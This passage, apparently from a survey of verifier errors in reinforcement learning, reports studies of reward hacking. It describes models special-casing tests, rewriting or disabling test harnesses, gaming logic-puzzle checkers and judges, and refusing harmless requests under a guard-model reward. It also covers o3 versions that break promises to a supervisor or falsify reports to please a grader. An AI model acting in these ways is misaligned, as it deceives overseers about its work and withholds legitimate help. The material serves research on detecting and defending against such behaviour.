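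The theory also predicts that random errors with a positive J only slow training, so models eventually reach the same accuracy as they would without the errors. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because the models trained on flipped verdicts were still behind when it ended.

A drift penalty changes that prediction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, extended Mroueh's formula for the success probability to include errors:

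new odds = starting odds × exp(J / (β √(q(1 − q) + ε)))

Success settles at about 0.60, compared with 0.81 for a perfect check, when the starting success probability is 0.25, β = 1, the FPR is 5% and the FNR is 20%. Longer training does not close this gap, because the errors weaken the reward but leave the penalty at full strength. With a much weaker penalty, such as β = 0.1, success under the formula is above 0.99 for both the imperfect and the perfect check.

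Gupta and Joshi report that randomly flipping verdicts lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a drift penalty and a fixed number of epochs. Those experiments also omitted GRPO's clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Errors shared by a whole group

Two checks with the same error rates can affect training differently. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns. The table shows the average reward on 90 other problems at the end of training, measured with correct verdicts.

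| What each flip changed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every result for one attempt | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test's result for one attempt | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping a whole group did little harm, while flipping attempts or single results independently lowered Qwen3's score by two to three points. Most of the figures for flipped results come from only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

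Groups in which every attempt fails help to explain this. If all eight verdicts in such a group are flipped together, the eight failures become eight passes and the advantages are still zero. If each verdict has its own 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of these groups get at least one false pass. A lone false pass has an advantage of +2.65, so training strongly reinforces a wrong program in a group that should have had no effect.

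In a group with both passes and failures, flipping every verdict reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability 10%, the average advantage is 80% of its correct value, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3 stayed within one point of its normal result with up to 20% of groups flipped and within about two points at 30%, but did much worse at 40% and above. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the uncertainty is larger than one point.

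Models differ in how many wrong rewards they tolerate. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Results from Qwen's math models need particular caution. Random rewards, for which J is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test problems in training, because it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raised the score. This uncertainty affects much of the evidence on wrong verdicts, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

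### Errors that repeat

Most real errors are not redrawn each time. A wrong reference answer, for example, rejects every correct attempt at its problem.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a dataset whose reference answers were all supposedly wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. Earlier work had reported that models trained on this data learned almost as well as models trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang removed the problems with correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769, whose reference answers were mistakes the same model had made.

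A model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers. The average loss over five math benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The model received much more reward from the wrong answers than from correct ones because it already tended to make those mistakes.

Wrong reference answers differ from random flips, and calculating J for each problem shows why. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, every correct attempt fails, so the FNR is 100%. Wrong attempts that match the reference pass, so the FPR is above zero and J is negative. Training on the whole set can still help if enough of the other reference answers are right, but it teaches the generator the wrong answer to this problem.

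Human mistakes have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a popular set of SQL questions, and corrected 62% of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original tasks gave 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Incomplete test suites did much less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five runs for each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task instead. The training setup was otherwise identical, and Zhang scored both versions on new tasks with the larger type of suite.

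The original, weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had little effect on what the model learned. On new tasks, the model trained with the larger test suites scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives and found that about 48% were definitely wrong programs, not just harmless disagreements between the test suites. But their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single faulty program to reinforce repeatedly.

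The models were small and the tasks and runs fairly short, so results may differ at larger scale. The survey's main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, and repeated errors that the generator can't exploit cause gradual or limited harm. Errors that the generator learns to trigger are more dangerous and can make training collapse.

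### Repairing the check

Better tests prevent wrong verdicts, but they don't always produce a better generator. Zhang's larger test suites barely improved the generator, and the hidden database copies that Rai and colleagues used for SQL also had no clear benefit. Correcting the BIRD tasks helped much more, probably because a wrong reference query makes the check reject correct queries every time.

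Developers can find weak test suites before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. The count predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi reported that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

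Checking rejected answers again can correct false negatives. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to review only the answers that the matcher had rejected. This added about 6% overhead to training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems prone to false negatives, with and without TinyV.

| Test problems | Qwen2.5, matcher only | Qwen2.5, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math, matcher only | Qwen2.5-Math, with TinyV |
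|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain was on HardVerify-Math, a set that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to match. On the other three sets, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math.

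TinyV probably helped in part by reducing the number of groups with no training signal. Early in training, the matcher found no correct attempt for about 50% of problems, while a review by language models found none for 35%. In the remaining 15% of problems, the generator had produced a correct answer, but the matcher rejected it and it went unrewarded. A second reviewer can also add false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report TinyV's false positive rate.

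### Correcting the update

If the error rates are known, a training program can correct for them without changing the check. One method, the *backward correction*, replaces each reward r of 1 or 0 with

(r − FPR) / J

If a check passes 5% of wrong attempts and fails 20% of right ones, correcting for these error rates makes the reward about 1.27 for a pass and −0.07 for a fail. The corrected reward then averages 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones, which are the rewards a perfect check would give.

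The correction must be applied after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. It multiplies the average update by 1/J, so if J is the same for every task, raising the learning rate has the same effect. The correction is more useful when J varies between tasks or when there is a drift penalty, because it restores the balance among the tasks or between the reward and the penalty. Dividing by a small J also amplifies the noise in each update.

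A *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate (FNR). Gupta and Joshi describe a version that estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier. When a check rejected answers because of their format, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real checks, the gain was only 1.2–2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of learned reward models from data and gained up to 6.7 points on math and 1.5 on code.

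Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an attempt is right. When Zhu and Kang made half of the reference answers wrong, a forward correction with the true error rates did no better than plain GRPO. On the original BIRD tasks, it gave no consistent gain either. A correction based on average error rates can't help with a problem whose own J is negative, because it would have to reverse the update for that problem and leave the others unchanged. That would require knowing which reference answers are wrong, and a developer who knew that could fix them instead.

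### Error rates can change during training

The share of passing attempts that are correct can change during training even when the check's error rates do not, so a figure measured before training may not hold later. Suppose a check passes 5% of incorrect attempts and fails 20% of correct ones. Only 25% of passing attempts are correct when the generator gets 2% of its attempts right, but 94% are correct when it gets 50% right.

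The error rates can change too, because the generator starts making different mistakes. Suppose the duration suite has no empty-string test. At first, 900 of 1,000 functions are wrong. Of these, 810 fail on ordinary inputs and 90 fail only on an empty string, so the FPR is 90/900, or 10%. Later, 300 functions are wrong, but 180 of them fail only on an empty string, so the FPR is 60% even though the tests haven't changed.

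There is some evidence from outside training that a verifier's error rates depend on the generator and the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Average error rates measured on easy problems could therefore be very misleading for hard ones.

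Plesner and colleagues saw a related problem during training when they replaced test execution with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a final reward of 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct work they saw, so that rate alone would not have been enough to tell them apart. Each result comes from a single run.

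A more accurate check may also bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that the answer checker xVerify was far more accurate than the popular Math-Verify on fixed test data, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. They recommend measuring the check's false-positive and false-negative rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward.

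## Outputs that pass the check without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means earning the reward by passing the check without doing the task the check is meant to verify. It doesn't require intent. GRPO gives every passing attempt in a group the same advantage, so training reinforces wrong outputs that pass in the same way as correct ones.

### Why some errors grow

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits the pass rate p into two parts:

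p = g + h

Here g is the chance that an attempt passes and is correct, and h is the chance that it passes but is wrong. In the paper's terms, reward hacking means that p rises while g falls.

In the earlier example of a generator with two passing solutions, suppose the one it writes 20% of the time is an exploit and the one it writes 5% of the time is correct. When training has raised the pass rate from 25% to 95%, the exploit makes up about 91% of attempts and the correct solution about 4%, slightly less than before training.

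Exploits can also spread across tasks more easily than correct solutions. Each task needs a different correct program, but one exploit may pass on thousands of tasks, and each of those tasks then reinforces it. The false positives that Zhang found in weak test suites had no common pattern, which may be why they did not become more frequent during training.

Hard tasks make the problem worse because an exploit may be the only attempt in its group that passes. Wrong verdicts therefore do the most damage on outputs that the generator sometimes produces and can learn to repeat.

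### A single word as an exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built faults into a check to see how the faults would affect training. The tasks were sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the true answer. Besides correct answers, some versions of the check passed any output that contained a certain word, while others passed answers close to the right one or passed wrong answers at random.

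They trained two models for 500 steps, with four attempts per problem. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

| Fault in the check | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
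| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did fairly little harm because the models had nothing to learn from them. When the check rewarded the word "Certainly", the models put it at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once nearly every output contained the word, nearly every attempt passed, so the groups of attempts gave no further training signal and accuracy stopped rising. When the check rewarded the word "python", the models wrote code and made up its output, since they could not run it.

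The check's error rate before training would not have predicted these results. Egashira and colleagues also tried a check that accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version, but the models trained with it did worse, possibly because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

The same fault can be harmless for another model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the check were correct.

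An exploit also has to work reliably. When the "python" fault passed a wrong answer only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the fault and learned almost normally. This may be because a wrong answer containing "python" earned an average reward of 0.5, so a model that could solve more than half of the problems earned more by solving them. At 80%, the exploit's average reward was 0.8, slightly less than Qwen would earn at the 85.6% accuracy it reached with a correct check, which would fit the late recovery.

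### Frequency and conditional advantage

To find out which faults cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, using one training run for each. They measured two properties of each phrase before training. One was its frequency in the model's outputs. The other was its *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = average of A* over the outputs that contain phrase t

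A* is the advantage an output would get from a correct check. C(t) is positive if outputs with the phrase are right more often than the model's other outputs. These are four of the phrases:

| Phrase | Frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

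Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy leveled off early. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, the model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt, which contained those words. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm.

Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that accuracy loss follows initial frequency times conditional advantage. Those are the right factors, but a simple product doesn't fit the examples. The product for "reason step by" (about −0.017) is only twice as large as the product for "let me verify" (about −0.008), yet "reason step by" destroyed the model's accuracy and "let me verify" had almost no effect. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them.

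Gupta and Joshi also say the 50% fault was harmless because the conditional advantage was low. That can't be why under the original definition, because C(t) uses a correct check and doesn't depend on how often the fault occurs.

### Special-casing tests

A program special-cases its tests if it recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. For example, a function meant to convert durations to seconds could return 5,400 for "1h30m" without reading the hours or minutes, and it would fail on any input without a stored answer.

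In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a task that rewarded one exploit, then tested them on HumanEval for another, special-casing. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, special-cased programs rose from 4% to 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to identify the special-cased programs, because a program with an ordinary bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The model's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

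### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar exploit in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and states which go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple check applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and passes it if every train gets the right label. An answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it can't classify any other train.

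Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked each answer again to detect those that only listed names. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, one with the simple check and one with the renaming check. For the copy trained with the simple check, the rewards from the two checks stayed close until about step 250. The simple check's reward then kept rising while the renaming check's leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart (the maximum reward was 10). For the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

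Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5-nano's answers to 368 of them, including 184 of the 250 hardest, passed only the simple check. GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. More than 90% of such answers were on the harder half of the puzzles, which fits the idea that exploits are more common where correct solutions are rare.

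Helff and colleagues conclude that this behavior is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. Their training experiment supports a causal link, but their comparison of released models is weaker evidence because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards gave no such answers. A version of the larger Olmo model with longer reinforcement learning gave 13.

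Some answers listed specific cars in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. It could also be a side effect of a prompt that asked for a rule.

### Altering the test harness

The *test harness* is the software that runs the tests and reports the result. If a generator can edit the harness, one change can make any program pass.

In Countdown-Code, the task used by Khalifa and colleagues, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives a solution file and a test file, and can rewrite both. The training reward depended on the test's result and the output format. A separate program checked the arithmetic, but its result was never used as a reward.

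Only two of eight models trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. Two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then cheated on 80–90% of attempts at their peak during reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated.

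The examples also seem to have influenced how the models got around the check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not, changed the target to a number it could reach.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed the same kind of cheating step by step. They trained Phi-4-mini, which has 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems from the website LeetCode. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. The models could rewrite the test function, though they were not prompted to.

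In the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new ones. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they began replacing the tests with ones that always passed, and this soon became their most common behavior. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of cheating to too little reward from honest solutions, and they tested this in two ways. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. When they limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, cheating returned sooner at lower limits. A drop in cheating early in training therefore doesn't prove that it has stopped for good.

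### Trivially valid structured output

Structured output can pass a validator with almost no content. If a generator for a café's ordering system were rewarded for any valid order, it could return an order for one coffee no matter what the customer asked for.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic faults into checks for math answers, code and JSON tool calls (objects that name a function and its arguments). Automated search and a simple form of reinforcement learning both found outputs with high rewards and low correctness. The paper recommends *fuzzing* a check before training, or feeding it many unusual outputs to see what it accepts. It also recommends comparing the results of lenient and strict versions of the check.

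*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports an example from training a language model with the benchmark's checker as the reward. Part of the checker was a language model that judged the contents of tool calls. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its calls with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a general check on the style of the calls stopped this. The faulty calls still had a valid structure, so a schema check alone would not have caught them.

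### Refusals under guard models

A guard model can also serve as the check, with a reward for replies it labels safe. The generator can then easily earn the reward by refusing to answer.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how far this can go. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B on harmful requests, some of them disguised. In one version, the reward was 1 if the guard model labeled both the reasoning and the reply safe, and 0 otherwise. The other version combined the guard's labels with a score h from a separate model that rated helpfulness:

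| Reply | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or reply | the lower of −10 and h |
| Refusal | the lower of −5 and h |
| Anything else | h |

A refusal can therefore earn at most −5, while a safe and helpful answer can earn much more. The next table shows results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests. Two other models judged safety, so that the trained model could not score well just by exploiting its own guard.

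| Mode and training | Refusals | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, untrained | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Without reasoning, guard only | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Without reasoning, combined | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |
| With reasoning, untrained | 6.5% | 59.0% | 43.8% |
| With reasoning, guard only | 95.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| With reasoning, combined | 6.2% | 97.4% | 83.4% |

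Many of these refusals may be appropriate, since about 90% of the requests were harmful. But the model refused 96.6% of all 2,210 requests, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. All the training requests came from harmful categories, so training with the guard alone gave the model no incentive to answer any of them.

The combined reward nearly eliminated refusals but made replies somewhat less safe. WildGuard still rated over 97% of replies safe, but Qwen3-235B rated about one in seven unsafe. Since the model rarely refused, it usually responded to harmful requests with something the judges considered safe.

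Language models that judge correctness can also accept outputs that don't do the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a generator's outputs became the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted as correct. With another judge, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

### The integrity audit for proofs

A generator can make a proof easier by weakening the specification. In the earlier sorting example, deleting the requirement to keep the same items would let a program pass by returning an empty list. Verifiers also have commands for assuming a fact without proof, which people use while a proof is unfinished.

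Ma and colleagues run an *integrity audit* on every submission. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. It also searches for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, ignoring those already in the task.

The audit is part of the score:

s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof assumed a claim) + 2 (if the full proof passes the verifier and the audit)

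Ω is the share of proof obligations met, weighted as in the earlier discussion of partial credit. It is always between 0 and 1, which gives this order:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed proof | −2 or lower |

The penalty for submitting nothing prevents the generator from avoiding a low score that way. This penalty is harsher than the one for altering the specification, so the reward still slightly favors submitting an altered specification over submitting nothing.

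Suppose seven of eight attempts are genuine partial proofs that score 0.5, and the eighth changes the specification so that the verifier accepts it. If the reward were the verifier's verdict alone, the eighth attempt would get an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. With the audit, the eighth attempt scores at most 0, so its advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

The audit cannot guarantee this result in every group, because GRPO only compares attempts within a group. If the other seven attempts had all assumed their proofs and had equal scores, the one with the altered specification would get an advantage of +2.65.

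The main experiments don't make clear how much the audit helps, because the pass/fail reward that Ma and colleagues used for comparison also required a sound proof. Both versions therefore had protection against these exploits. In one published episode, the audit did catch and penalize an unsound shortcut.

### Can a generator game a compiler or a proof checker?

According to Gupta and Joshi, an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a generator can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. This is roughly true if it means that compilers and proof checkers rarely give a wrong result for the property they check.

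Reward hacking can occur even when the checker works correctly. A program that always returns 0 can compile, and a valid proof can establish a trivial statement. The software around the checker can also have faults. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of Lean benchmarks that found loopholes in test harnesses that inflated scores.

Even a sound proof of a fixed specification may not mean the real task is done. When Ma and colleagues trained a model to fix software bugs, each submission included a repair and a separate program that modeled the correct behavior, with a proof. In the run that fixed the most bugs, up to 88.1% of the proofs passed the verifier and the audit, but at most 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests.

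The weaker claim that these checks are harder to exploit than learned judges has better support. In Gupta and Joshi's comparison on math problems, a fine-tuned judge's reward diverged from true accuracy after about 450 steps. A rule-based checker led to lower final accuracy, but the generator did not learn to exploit it.

### Comparing defenses

Only seven of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested a defense against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. The percentages below come from different experiments, so they can be compared only within a study.

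| Defense | Without it | With it | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write access to the tests (Wu and Tang) | 99.9% cheating, 1.2% solved | 2.5% cheating, 15.2% solved | Yes |
| Penalty from a language-model judge (Wu and Tang) | 99.9% cheating, 1.2% solved | 31.6% cheating, 8.1% solved | Yes |
| Lower reward for signs of a shortcut inside the model (Wu and Tang) | 99.9% cheating, 1.2% solved | 24.9% cheating, 12.0% solved | Yes |
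| Removing cheating examples from fine-tuning data (Khalifa and colleagues) | 80–90% cheating at its peak | Almost no cheating, about 78% solved | Yes |
| Renaming objects in the check (Helff and colleagues) | Reward gap of 3.5 | Gap near 0 | Yes |
| Trusted check on every second step (Egashira and colleagues) | Collapse | No collapse | Yes |
| Training the judge on known exploits (in Gupta and Joshi) | 655 false positives per run | 42 per run | Yes |
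| Hardening graders for tool-using agents (in Gupta and Joshi) | 6.5% exploits | 0.8% exploits | No |
| Repairing exploitable coding tasks (in Gupta and Joshi) | 11 exploitable tasks | 2 exploitable tasks | No |

Isolating the test harness is the simplest defense, and it had the largest effect in Wu and Tang's experiments on Phi-4-mini. They measured cheating by giving the trained models write access to the tests. The model trained with an isolated harness had never had that access before, and its cheating rate was 2.5%. They removed write access to measure the share of problems the models solved.

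Their more elaborate defense uses a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from sentences about doing the work properly. They lowered the reward for attempts that scored high on the shortcut side. This helped more than the language-model judge, but much less than removing write access. It may be more useful where developers can't close the loophole.

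Filtering the fine-tuning data requires a reliable check only once, before reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues removed the solutions that passed the test but failed the arithmetic, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then had almost no tendency to cheat. Filtering would not have stopped the two models that learned to cheat without any examples of cheating.

They also tried other defenses on the model fine-tuned with the cheating examples. Lowering the reward for a cheating pass from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 kept cheating below 20% while the share of problems solved kept rising. Larger penalties worked better. But in a group without a correct attempt, a single cheating pass would still have the highest reward, and GRPO's rescaling could give it a large advantage. Instructions in the prompt not to change the tests also reduced cheating, but the stricter wording reduced the share of problems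 solved to zero.

Occasional trusted checks work better against some faults than others. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a trusted check on one step in ten was mostly enough when a fault had only made accuracy level off, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required one on every second step. In most cases the models kept the exploit and combined it with correct answers. The faulty check then passed everything and had no further effect, so the models learned mainly from the trusted steps.

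Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process fixed nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total. Nobody then trained a generator on the repaired tasks to see whether it passed the checks without doing the task less often.

Hidden tests have the least direct evidence. They prevent a generator from copying expected answers out of the test file. Ma and colleagues used them in the reward for bug fixes but did not train a comparison model with visible tests, so it is unclear how much hiding the tests contributed to the improvement. Hidden tests can still miss errors, and training can reinforce those errors even if the generator never sees the tests.

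## Effects of learned reward hacking on other behavior

A generator that learns to pass its check without doing the task may do so on only one kind of problem or on others as well. In Countdown-Code, models trained on one exploit began to special-case tests on other problems. More seriously, the training may also change behavior unrelated to tests, such as whether a model keeps a promise or reports honestly on its work.

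*Emergent misalignment* is harmful or dishonest behavior that appears in many situations after training on something much narrower. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite that work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) as evidence that rewarding overt hacking can increase misbehavior on prompts unlike those in training. They say the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

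Another explanation is that reinforcement learning can shift the model's character. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, the training that turns a language model into an assistant fixes some traits firmly, such as helpfulness, and others loosely, such as honesty. Reinforcement learning can then change this character because it uses a lot of computation and very different data. A model could become less honest this way without reasoning about graders.

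### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a test suite, a learned reward model or a monitor.

A model can hack rewards without being reward-seeking in this sense. For example, it might have a fixed habit of marking difficult tests as skipped, whatever the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model might never cheat if the checks on its work are accurate, but its behavior would change if it learned that the grader rewarded something else.

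In ordinary training, a reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from one that tries to do what the user wants. If the tests for the duration function are accurate, both models write a correct function and get the same advantage. Their behavior differs only when they have reason to think that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

Some versions of OpenAI's o3 model openly stated whether they were following the user or the grader. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model followed the grader. On tests designed to bring out such behavior, two versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts.

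Written reasoning doesn't reveal every case of grader awareness, though. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest test for reward-seeking is to describe the grader's preferences in the prompt and see whether the model follows them, but capable models may recognize this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted code in the style the user preferred.

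Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models responded, so a model could not just copy the behavior of models in the text.

An early version of the method described only one authority's preferences, and it failed because models inferred that the other authorities shared them. For example, after one model learned from the documents that EU law favored a certain coding style, it inferred that OpenAI's leadership wanted that style too.

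The final version set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader: comprehensions, users: loops) − R(grader: loops, users: comprehensions)

R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. Højmark and colleagues often converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

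The method was tested on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. On short Python tasks, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 points. But the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four kinds of task, perhaps because the original model already did.

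A single gap in the grader's favor could also occur because the documents about the grader happened to be more convincing. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more reliable because every version trains on the same documents.

### Later versions of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding style choices, six pairs of authorities (drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), and the two directions of each conflict.

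On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. The gaps between those three changed much less, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

Choosing between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so the next experiment used a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then decide whether to break the promise to complete the work. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and company leaders who demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

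| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In one transcript, the late version wrote that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its promise, and decided to break it. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

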